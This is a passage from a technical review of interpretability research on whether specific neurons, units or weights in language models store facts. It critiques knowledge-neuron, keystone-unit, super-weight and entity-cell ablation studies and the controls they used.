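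The cutoff on attribution scores is a more serious problem. With a threshold of 0.10, a neuron that scores 0.09 on all nine wordings never counts, although it may matter more to the fact than one that scores 0.11 once and zero otherwise. A low consistency score shows that most of the neurons counted are tied to a single wording, the kind Dai and colleagues filtered out, but the fact may still have others that score more consistently across wordings.

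Causal tracing, like attribution, is sensitive to wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring where models keep facts, applied causal tracing to the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Tracing located the fact at layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". This is only one example, though, and the traces still tended to land in a similar region of the model.

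### Erasing a fact for one wording only

Chen and colleagues next erased the neurons by setting their weights to zero. These were almost certainly the outgoing weights, because a companion test adds word embeddings to the same weights, as Dai and colleagues did. The edit should therefore have the same effect as zeroing the neurons' activations.

They erased either the neurons found for one wording or the union of the neurons found for all wordings, and scored the result in three ways. Reliability is the share of original questions that the model gets wrong after the erasure. Generalisation is the same measure for reworded questions. Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the model's answer stays the same. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, using five passages at a time. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8b, including those for a third set of neurons chosen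 by another method.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original question wrong | Rewordings wrong | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| Consistent | All wordings' | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Steadiest across wordings | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

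For inconsistent facts, the effect of erasing one wording's neurons carried over to the rewordings at a rate of only 0.04. The model still answered at least 96% of the reworded questions correctly, so it could produce the fact without those neurons. The rates for GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b were similarly low, at 0.09 and 0.11.

The erasure wasn't very effective even with the original wording, since the model still answered about two thirds of those questions correctly, for both consistent and inconsistent facts. The neurons affect the model's answers to one wording, and it may need them to answer that wording for some facts, but for most facts it doesn't.

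Erasing the union raised generalisation to 0.40, meaning the model got 40% of the reworded questions wrong. It also more than doubled perplexity and lowered locality from 0.90 (the paper's text gives 0.80) to 0.50, meaning the model changed its answer to half of the unrelated questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a changed answer is not always a newly wrong one, but it is still hard to call these neurons specific to the fact.

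Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that an inconsistent fact has no fixed set of neurons. But the sets barely overlap, so their union is much larger than any single set, and this test had no random-neuron control. Erasing the same number of random neurons might also have doubled perplexity and spoiled many answers, so we can't tell whether the model lost the fact or was damaged more generally.

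The last row of the table points in a different direction. To choose these neurons, Chen and colleagues looked at each neuron's score across all the wordings and combined the average and the spread:

0.7 × average − 0.3 × standard deviation

They kept the highest-ranking neurons. Erasing them spoiled the answers to 34% of the original questions and 30% of the rewordings, nearly the same as for consistent facts, with little damage elsewhere. Many "inconsistent" facts therefore seem to have neurons that matter across wordings, which are missed when each wording is examined separately. However, this choice of neurons had no random control either, and the experimenters apparently tested the neurons on the same wordings they had used to choose them.

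*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), which looks for neurons that serve a fact in several languages, also recommends using several queries per fact. It argues that a model's performance varies so much between queries that a single query may locate the wrong neurons. Another option is to erase features instead of neurons. In their study of features, Chen and colleagues report that this removed private information more successfully and held up better when they reworded the query.

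### Do the neurons belong to the question?

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, query localisation, in which each wording has its own knowledge neurons and the attention layers select the right ones when the model receives the question. They treat facts whose wordings share neurons as a special case.

To test the first half of this, they suppressed activations and recorded how far the answer's probability fell. They also enhanced the activations and looked for a rise. For each question, they compared its own neurons with four other sets: neurons found for any of the other wordings, those found for more than one of them, those found for all of them, and a random set matched only in number.

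Suppressing the question's own neurons had a large effect. For inconsistent facts, suppressing any of the other sets had a much smaller one. As in the earlier experiments, random neurons are a weak control for neurons picked by attribution. The other wordings' neurons are far better controls because they came from the same method, fact and answer. Their union was probably larger than the set of the question's own neurons, yet suppressing it had less effect. Neurons common to all the other wordings had the smallest effect, but this means little because that set is nearly empty for an inconsistent fact.

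This is reasonable evidence that a neuron's influence can be specific to one wording. It is weaker evidence of where the fact is stored, because a neuron tied to one phrasing might detect the phrasing while other parts of the model produce the answer.

To test the second half of the proposal, Chen and colleagues found the token positions that received the most attention in each head and turned that attention down. The activations of the question's own knowledge neurons fell sharply, and so did the probability of the answer. The activations of the other wordings' neurons and of random neurons changed little. These controls vary only which neurons are measured, and Chen and colleagues did not turn down an equal amount of attention elsewhere for comparison. The positions that receive the most attention also probably include the attention sink at the start of the text, so the intervention may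 disturb much more than the recall of a fact. MLP neurons depend on attention for nearly all their information about earlier words, so a fall in their activations would be expected under almost any account of how recall works.

#### Different formats in newer models

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) changed the question more drastically in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They asked for the same fact in several formats, including an open question, a blank to fill in, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a set of on/off switches for all the model's MLP neurons and attention heads. The training rewarded switching off as few parts as possible, spoiling the target answer, and preserving the model's answers for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same format.

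In the open model OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts found for a country's official language in one format cut accuracy on that combination of fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Even when Elhelo and colleagues let the sets for different formats overlap, the sets shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

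They chose the parts using five wordings per format and tested them on two others. Within a format, the effect carried over to the new wordings, which suggests that the scatter in the earlier study came partly from locating neurons with one wording at a time.

This test includes both kinds of off-target control, so it is strong evidence that some parts are specific to a fact in a given format. But the training searched for parts with that property. Elhelo and colleagues answer that they measured the effects on held-out wordings and facts. That rules out a fluke, but other parts may serve the fact in every format, and the search would have avoided them.

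They also argue that the result can't come from one shared store with a separate reader for each format. Damage to a reader would spoil every fact in its format, and damage to a fact in the store would spoil that fact in every format, but they saw neither. A reader that serves only one fact in one format would fit the results, but they say that such a reader already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction doesn't matter. It does matter for the claim about storage, because damaging that reader would block access to the fact in one format while leaving the stored fact intact.

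In Gemma-2-9B, removing the parts for a question about which country a landmark is in lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it could reason first. The model still had much of what it needed to answer.

### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar instead of facts. They took their sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They hid the determiner ("those" or "that") and searched BERT-base for the neurons that raised the probability of the correct one. They ran the search for 283 determiner-noun combinations, using 1,000 sentences for each.

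Neuron 1094 in the tenth block turned up for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in the eleventh block turned up for most singular combinations and no plural ones.

Setting the plural neuron's activation to zero lowered the probability of plural words, including "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. It raised the probability of most singular words and had little effect on most words that go with both singular and plural nouns. There was no random-neuron control, but few random neurons would separate singular from plural words this well. The neuron clearly affects the choice of determiner and is specific to something close to plurality.

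Zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can correctly describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule for plurals.

#### Is grammar as localised as facts?

To compare grammar with facts, they took the pattern of attribution scores over all neurons for each of n prompts, scaled each pattern to length 1, and measured how alike the patterns were:

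R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of the n patterns. The score is 1 if the patterns are identical (σ₁² = n) and 0 if they have nothing in common (σ₁² = 1). With two prompts, the score is the cosine of the angle between their patterns. The table gives the range over the determiner–noun agreement tests and over the PARAREL relations.

| Model | Grammar | Facts |
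|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT and LLaMA-2, grammar scores fell well within the range for facts, but in GPT-2 every grammar test scored below every factual relation. The evidence that grammar and facts are equally localised therefore comes mainly from BERT, where the neurons for both were also in the same upper layers.

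Grammar neurons and knowledge neurons are also alike in that changing them seldom changed the model's answer as intended. In four tests on BERT, suppressing the grammar neurons lowered the share of correct choices by between 2.0 and 5.2 percentage points, with the largest drop from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Suppressing grammar neurons had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2 than in the smaller models, and Niu and colleagues suggest that each neuron matters less as models grow.

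These results are evidence against the claim that the model depends on the neurons, but weaker evidence against the claim that the neurons carry information. Changing even 5% of the choices by zeroing one or two of 36,864 neurons is a considerable effect.

#### Neurons that turn up for everything

Some of the neurons that attribution finds may not be specific to either grammar or facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts and keeping the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter".

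Four of these eight are also in the lists that Niu and colleagues published for GPT-2. Neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 are listed for the choice of "himself" over "herself", and neuron 2173 for the choice of singular verbs. A researcher who had run only the factual search or only the grammar search could have named these four neurons too narrowly, as knowledge neurons in the first case and as gender or number neurons in the second.

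When Balogh zeroed each prompt's top 20 neurons, the probability of the right answer *rose* by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that attribution finds neurons that influence the output, not neurons that store the fact, and that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", whatever the question. The rise is puzzling, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either the neurons interact or the ranking included some with negative scores. Balogh also tested only one layer of one model and did not filter out neurons that only one wording had picked. Still, checking whether the "knowledge neurons" for one fact also turn up for 19 others takes little compute and tests specificity directly.

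### Are such patterns knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", which make certain words likely in certain contexts but are not knowledge. They argue that someone who knows a fact can still answer when the question is reworded. For example, a person who knows that the capital of Canada is Ottawa also knows which country Ottawa is the capital of, and a person who knows that a dentist treats a toothache knows who treats tooth pain.

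They tested this with ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer instead of removing neurons. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Across several hundred such edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, at least 96% worked on the original prompt, but only about a quarter to a third carried over to the reversed question and a little over half to a synonym.

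This argument may set too strict a test for knowledge. Language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to give it in the other even when nobody has edited them, as Elhelo and colleagues note from earlier research. If a model has to give a fact in both directions to know it, then many unedited models don't know the facts being tested, and no experiment could show which neurons store them. It is safer to conclude only that the edits changed how the model completes certain phrases, without changing everything that depends on the fact.

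The BERT experiments invited the inference that if a few neurons have high scores and affect the answer, they store a fact. The grammar results undermine that inference, because the same evidence exists for "those horses", where there is no fact to store. They don't show that fact neurons don't exist, since one method can locate two kinds of thing, and a model may well use the same mechanism for both.

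Researchers who still work with neurons tend to defend them on practical grounds. Despite their own results, Chen and colleagues still consider neurons a meaningful unit of study, because they are the most natural parts of the network and make findings easier to check and apply. Niu and colleagues grant that information is concentrated in the neurons they found, but think the rest of the model determines the final answer. Neither group's results rule out using neurons to predict which answers an edit will change, as long as researchers check the predictions on other wordings and other facts.

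## Neurons whose removal breaks the whole model

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, contains three units that seem to store the capital of France. In *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched them off one after another and asked the model "What is the capital of France?" The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit off, 0.46 with two off and 0.000005 with all three off, at which point about 30,700 other tokens were more likely. Zeroing the knowledge neurons in BERT had lowered the right answer's probability by only 29%.

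But these units have no particular connection with France. Switching them off also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.86 to about 22,000 and reduced its scores on seven benchmarks, from graduate-level science to coding, to zero. The model may still store the capital of France, but it can't name it because it can't give a sensible answer to anything.

General damage of this kind, rather than the loss of stored knowledge, could explain any large ablation effect. If the whole model depends on the ablated neurons, removing them will impair its recall of the fact along with everything else it does. A random-neuron control can't rule this out, because most neurons matter little to the model as a whole, so removing a random set will do much less damage.

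### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such sets and called their members keystone neurons. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. Most researchers count neurons more narrowly, so "units" is a safer word for what they ablated. Their total for Llama-3.1-8B is 1,245,184, which counts every MLP neuron twice (once in an incoming matrix and once in the outgoing one) and adds the attention units. Counting each MLP neuron once and leaving out the attention units would give 458,752.

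To find keystone units, they gave the model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a primary-school maths problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the absolute size of every unit's activation over the model's whole response. Within each matrix of each layer, they kept only the units whose averages were among the highest for all four prompts. They then ranked these units and zeroed the highest-ranked ones, trying several cut-offs.

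In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 units, or 0.0072% of the total, lowered accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) from 0.713 to 0. Zeroing 90 random units instead lowered it only to 0.706. In all 19 models that Ji and colleagues tested, zeroing a small set of units reduced accuracy on MMLU, two mathematics benchmarks and a coding benchmark to exactly zero. They chose the cut-offs by watching for a collapse, which makes the consistency across models less surprising. The main finding is how small the sets are, at most 0.24% of a model's units and usually far less.

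The sets also hardly depend on which prompts are used to find them. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts that had no questions in common, the resulting sets overlapped by 74% to 97%, depending on the model.

#### What a score of zero means

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything but could still pick a letter would score about 25%. A score of zero means the model did not produce an answer the grading program could read, so it is not evidence about what the model knows.

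Qin and colleagues' zeros have the same meaning. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, they used a very lenient rule that counted a response as correct if it contained any word of the right answer. The three large models they tested still scored zero, but a filter had first marked incoherent responses as failures.

### The further controls

Ninety random units are a weak control because they match the keystone units only in number. Ji and colleagues therefore ran several other controls, with the following results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

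| What the experimenters did | MMLU | MATH500 | Perplexity on web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.713 | 0.496 | 11.78 |
| Zeroed the 90 keystone units | 0 | 0 | 522 |
| Zeroed 90 random units | 0.706 | 0.486 | 11.83 |
| Zeroed 90 random units of one matrix type | 0.702–0.718 | 0.450–0.498 | not given |
| Zeroed 90 units with large weights | 0.676 | 0.295 | 13.60 |
| Zeroed 14,272 random units | 0.497 | 0.130 | 19.02 |
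| Zeroed 144,064 random units | 0 | 0 | 7,910 |
| Fixed the keystone units at their means | 0 | 0 | not given |
| Swapped ordinary units in for the keystone units | 0 | 0 | 3,647 |

Drawing all the random units from one type of matrix tests whether the keystone units matter only because of the type of matrix they are in. This restriction made little difference in Llama. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keystone set is larger, at 1,077 units, and zeroing that many random units in the attention layers' key matrices lowered the MATH500 score from 0.748 to 0.628, a noticeable loss but far from a collapse.

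When the experimenters zeroed increasing numbers of random units, all four benchmark scores reached zero only at 144,064 units, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set. They report this as 10% of all units, but it is closer to 12% of the total they use elsewhere. The counts are consistent with taking the same share of every matrix in every block, so the random units were at least well spread over the layers.

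The list doesn't include a control matched for activation size. Ji and colleagues chose the keystone units for their large activations, and zeroing a large activation changes the residual stream more than zeroing a small one. Units with equally large activations on one kind of prompt, but not on all four, would have been a much better comparison. They would have tested whether being active *across tasks* matters, which is the paper's main idea, or whether zeroing any 90 very active units would have the same effect.

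In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 units in order of activation size. Perplexity rose faster than when they masked random units, but by far less than when they masked the few units their own method had found. So removing units with large activations may not be enough to break a model. But they judged this comparison by perplexity, which can miss a collapse.

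#### What the replacement test replaces

One of these controls, which Ji and colleagues call "same-layer same-module random replacement", brought accuracy to zero. A reader could easily misread this as showing that the model also collapses when ordinary units are removed from the same layers as the keystone units, which would mean that the layers explain the whole effect.

Ji and colleagues replaced each keystone unit with a randomly chosen unit from the same layer and matrix, apparently by copying that unit's weights, and left the ordinary units in place. The test is therefore a second way to ablate the keystone units, without setting them to zero. It helps answer the objection that zero was an unnatural value, but it doesn't show how much damage comes from removing ordinary units in those layers.

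The replacements harmed Llama even more than zeros did, with a perplexity of 3,647 compared with 522 for zeros. Both methods removed the same units, so the difference must come from what replaced them.

#### Means fail as well

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the model would still work if the keystone units' activations were held constant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced each activation with either the unit's mean over a response or its value at the first generated token, taking these values from each of the four prompts in turn. Every version reduced all four scores to zero. They conclude that the model needs the precise activation at each token.

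This seems to conflict with their finding that keystone units' activations vary little relative to their size. Perhaps a relatively small variation in a very large activation is still enough to matter, especially in 90 units at once. The constants may also have been poorly chosen. Each came from a single response, and if the experimenters averaged absolute values, as they did when choosing the units, any negative activation would have become positive. The result rules out the simplest version of the fixed-setting account, in which one constant per unit is enough, but it doesn't establish that keystone units carry much information about the text.

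### When random units do harm

Zeroing 126 random units in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 0.942 to 0.638, while MMLU stayed at 0.82. The set probably did not include a keystone unit, since a random draw of that size would include one only about 1% of the time.

Random ablation lowered MATH500 scores by 14 to 37 percentage points in the Qwen3 models and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, but by no more than 6 points in the other twelve models. Most of the vulnerable models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a slightly damaged model that writes thousands of words has many chances to make a mistake. If this explains the larger losses, a random baseline measured on one-word answers will not apply to long ones.

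Zeroing random units in the base version of Gemma-3-1B raised its perplexity on C4 from 313 to 3,069 but lowered it on Wikipedia text from 347 to 123. The same ablation is very unlikely to have made the model so much worse at predicting one kind of text and so much better at predicting another. A perplexity above 300 is also implausible for an intact model of this size, given that Llama-3.2-1B scored 13. The measurement was probably faulty, so the tenfold rise on C4 is poor evidence that these random units mattered.

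A model can also collapse without a large rise in perplexity. Zeroing the keystone units of Qwen3-8B brought all four accuracies to zero but raised perplexity on C4 only from 15.74 to 19.53. The intact Qwen3-0.6B has a perplexity of 29.97 and answers 53% of MMLU questions correctly, so the broken model was still better at predicting text than a small working one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token given the real text so far, whereas on a benchmark the model has to continue from its own output. A fault that makes it repeat itself, for example, could ruin every answer but barely affect perplexity.

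In a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 69 to 521 with the keystone units off and to a similar level, 501, with random units off. But MMLU accuracy fell from 0.477 to 0 with the keystone units off and only to 0.458 with random units off. An experimenter who checks for general damage with perplexity alone may therefore miss a collapse or see one that isn't there.

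### A handful of units that fail together

Qin and colleagues found much smaller sets by another method. They took one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to the model's input 100 times, and ranked units by how much their activations changed. Then they masked the top-ranked units one by one until the model's perplexity on the passage rose at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units.

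Most of these critical units belong to the outgoing matrices of MLP layers. They are probably coordinates of the layer's output y, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. They are not MLP neurons in the usual sense, since Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, which has only about 2.4 million MLP neurons.

Lost information alone can't explain the size of the damage. Masking three units in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. A far higher perplexity means that the model confidently predicted wrong tokens. The zeros must have disrupted the later layers so that their output was worse than a uniform guess, an extreme case of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

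In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units. The table gives the perplexities for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Critical units masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The model works almost normally as long as one of the four units is intact. Researchers inferred degenerate knowledge neurons from the same pattern, in which the model keeps giving the right answer until the last group is removed. Here, though, the units back each other up in keeping the whole model working. A sudden drop at the last step is therefore evidence that the groups store a particular fact only if the experimenter also shows that other facts survive.

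### One weight is enough

Zeroing a single weight can be enough to break a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in the 2023 model Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on C4 rose from 7.08 to 764. As a control, they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than that one, and average accuracy was still 69.2%.

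This is the single outgoing weight through which an MLP neuron in the third block writes to coordinate 3,968 of the residual stream. Zeroing the neuron's activation would remove this contribution along with the neuron's other outputs, so it would presumably do much the same damage.

The neuron's activation is already large, and the super weight multiplies it into an enormous value in the residual stream. That value stays in the stream through all the later blocks, with the same size and at the same position whatever the prompt. Other researchers had already described such values as massive activations. Without the super weight, this value shrinks by 75%, and the model assigns more probability to very common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubles, and that of a comma rises about tenfold.

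Yu and colleagues tried the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model's top word was "cold", with a probability of 81.4%. After they removed the super weight, the top word was "the", at 9.0%. Someone who tested only this prompt might wrongly conclude that a single weight stores the fact that winter is cold.

To see how much of the harm comes from the shrunken activation, the researchers removed the weight but restored the original activation. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy on average. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven benchmarks the restored score matches the intact model's to two decimal places, while the other five scores are still far below the intact model's. The two matches look like a copying error, and the other five benchmarks alone give a recovery of about 31%. With either figure, removing the weight must also do harm in some way other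 than shrinking the activation.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models. In each model, they zeroed one to six weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for it or used in their own work. Perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in every model. They then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, which had no measurable effect.

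Their conclusion that not all language models depend on super weights doesn't follow, because they searched the second group by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already found that super weights are not always the largest. Three of the five models also appear in the other studies, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90 keystone units, Llama-3.2-1B has 22, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapses when it loses 11 critical ones, so ranking by size most likely missed the weights these models depend on. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence on a few whole experts, the sub-networks that some models choose between at each token.

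In one of the five replications, OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues scored each question by checking which of four given answers the model gave the highest probability, so the model never had to write anything. The remaining accuracy suggests that the model had kept much of its knowledge but lost the ability to express it.

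### Beating random neurons is easy

In the keystone study, Ji and colleagues selected neurons with large weights without looking at any question, answer or activation. Zeroing these neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered MMLU from 0.757 to 0.452 and MATH500 from 0.748 to 0.108, while zeroing the same number of random units left the scores at 0.745 and 0.688. The usual comparison with random units would imply that the selected neurons hold a large share of the model's general knowledge and nearly all its mathematics, which is implausible for a set chosen by the size of its weights.

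If ablating a set of neurons does more damage than ablating random ones, that doesn't show that the set stores a fact, however large the difference. Ablating the keystone units has produced a larger difference than ablating any knowledge neurons, because the whole model depends on those units.

Methods that look for the neurons storing a particular fact are also quite likely to find neurons that the whole model depends on, because a neuron that affects every answer will affect the one being tested, however the experimenter words the prompt.

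In the first version of the BERT study, zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons hardly affected an unrelated fact, which answers this objection. The work on degenerate knowledge neurons did not measure how suppression affected other facts, so its large margins over random neurons could mean that the neurons store the fact or that the model needs them for almost any question.

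## Entity cells and relation neurons: using other facts as the control

Two recent studies use off-target controls, testing the ablated model on other facts as well as the target. One looks for single neurons specific to one person or thing, and the other looks for groups of neurons specific to one relation, such as which company makes a product.

### One neuron for one name

Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single cells that each respond to one familiar person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons in seven language models and had the most success with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. They call an MLP neuron an entity cell if it responds to one entity (a person, place or other named thing) and writes something characteristic of that entity to the residual stream.

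They took 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities, and put each name into prompts like "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". Dai and colleagues had reworded a single fact, whereas these prompts keep the name and change what is asked about it. For each prompt, the experimenters recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted it to z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and scored the neuron by

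S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. The score favours neurons that are both strongly and consistently active, but with few prompts, consistency can count for too much. A neuron with z-values of 10 and 8 scores 81, while one with values of 4 and 4.1 scores about 328. Yona and colleagues report using only two prompts per entity, and among roughly 530,000 neurons, some pairs of values will agree closely by chance. Chance agreement would probably not survive further training, though, and 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron in the version of the model trained to follow instructions.

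For 198 entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and "Paris" also led to a single neuron across several scripts, so these cells don't just detect one string of letters. Some entities share a cell. Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the experimenters measured the activations. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, so the last word can't be all that matters.

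### Negative ablation

Yona and colleagues did not simply zero the cells. They multiplied each cell's activation by a number α at every token position:

hⱼ → αhⱼ

They lowered α from 1, which changes nothing, to −3. Setting α = 0 would be ordinary activation zeroing. A negative α reverses the vector the neuron usually adds to the residual stream. If the neuron normally contributes (7, 0), it contributes nothing at α = 0 and (−21, 0) at α = −3, so the change to the residual stream is four times as large as with zeroing.

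This "negative ablation" is a different kind of test because it deletes no information; dividing the new activation by −3 gives back the old one. All the harm comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing, since the neuron now pushes later layers away from whatever it normally pushes them towards. The test can show that later layers respond to the neuron's output, but not that the model needs the neuron.

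Suppose the right answer's logit leads the runner-up's by 5, and the neuron contributes 1.5 of that lead. Zeroing the neuron leaves a lead of 3.5, so the model still answers correctly. At α = −3, the neuron subtracts 4.5, which puts the right answer behind by 1, and the model gets the question wrong even though it can answer correctly without the neuron. Yona and colleagues present negative ablation as evidence that the neuron is necessary, but only the result at zero would test necessity.

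### Obama, with Trump as the control

The candidate cell for Barack Obama is neuron 10941 in the third layer. At α = −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Donald Trump fell only to 0.996.

The score is based on the logarithm of the right answer's probability, with the model's performance on unfamiliar names as a baseline. If a score of 0 means that the model does no better than it would for an unfamiliar name, the loss is nearly complete. For example, if the right answer had a probability of 0.60 for Obama and 0.01 for an unfamiliar name, a score of 0.123 would correspond to a probability of less than 0.02.

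Trump is a sensible control. Both men have been US presidents, both appear often in the model's training data, and most questions about one make sense for the other. If the model could no longer answer any questions, it would have failed on Trump too.

But multiplying an activation has little effect where the activation is small. If the Obama cell has an activation of 2 on "Obama" and 0.02 on "Trump", α = −3 turns these into −6 and −0.06, so the model is almost unaltered on the Trump prompt. The Trump score shows that the cell barely activates for Trump, which is a real kind of specificity, but it doesn't show that an equally large change in activation would have left the Trump answer intact.

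The experimenter could test this by taking the vector that stopped the model recalling facts about Obama and adding it to the stream at Trump's name. If the model then failed to recall facts about Trump as well, any large change at a name in an early layer might have the same effect. Another control would be to reverse a different neuron that is equally active on "Obama". Yona and colleagues report neither comparison, so their ablation test used other entities as controls, but not other neurons.

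### From one cell to 200

Next they ran the test on all 200 candidates. They called a cell trustworthy if reversing it substantially harmed recall of its own entity without destabilising the model, and in their automated checks they also considered whether the cell was in an early layer. Checking that the model stays stable is important because altering a few neurons can easily break a whole model. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed, including 54% of those for people and 68% of those for places.

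The count of 131 is hard to judge without knowing how many other neurons would pass the same checks. If the experimenters had tested a different active neuron for each entity, perhaps almost none would have passed, or perhaps 50.

#### Switching a cell on

The second test asks whether activating a cell is sufficient. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the whole vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set the cell's activation to

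m + α(v − m)

where m is its average over entities and v is its usual value for the entity in question. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Even with the real name in place, the model passed only 109 of the 262 questions about the trustworthy entities, so they tested activation on those 109. With only the average vector at X, the model passed 1.8% of them. Activating the right entity's cell raised this to 63.3%, while activating another entity's cell left it at 1.8%. This is better evidence for entity cells than the amnesia test, because the results with the wrong cells show that strongly activating just any cell isn't enough.

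"Sufficient" needs some qualification, because the average vector already represents X as an entity of some kind and the question supplies the relation. The experimenters also tried nine values of α, from 1 to 200, and kept the best for each entity, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. If a cell's average is 0.1 and its usual value for Obama is 2.1, then α = 200 sets it to 400.1, far outside its normal range.

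#### Weaker results in other models

| Model | Trustworthy cells, of 200 | Trustworthy cells that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The activation test in this table uses a different criterion, based on how much of the answer's original probability returns, and allows up to five neurons per entity. In Llama and Mistral, most of the cells that passed the amnesia test failed the activation test. Disrupting a neuron can evidently harm recall of one entity and spare others even if the neuron is not a switch for that entity. In OLMo, reversing the target's cell also harmed the control.

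The Obama–Trump comparison was noisy in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, so Yona and colleagues instead showed London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. They disclose this, but a control chosen after seeing the results is weaker evidence of specificity.

### Access to facts, or the facts themselves

Yona and colleagues think neuron 10941 helps the model identify Obama as the subject of the text, and that later layers use this to retrieve his birthplace, wife and party from many other parts of the model. They don't conclude that the neuron stores these facts itself. If they are right, reversing the neuron stops the model from identifying Obama, so it loses access to all of the facts at once.

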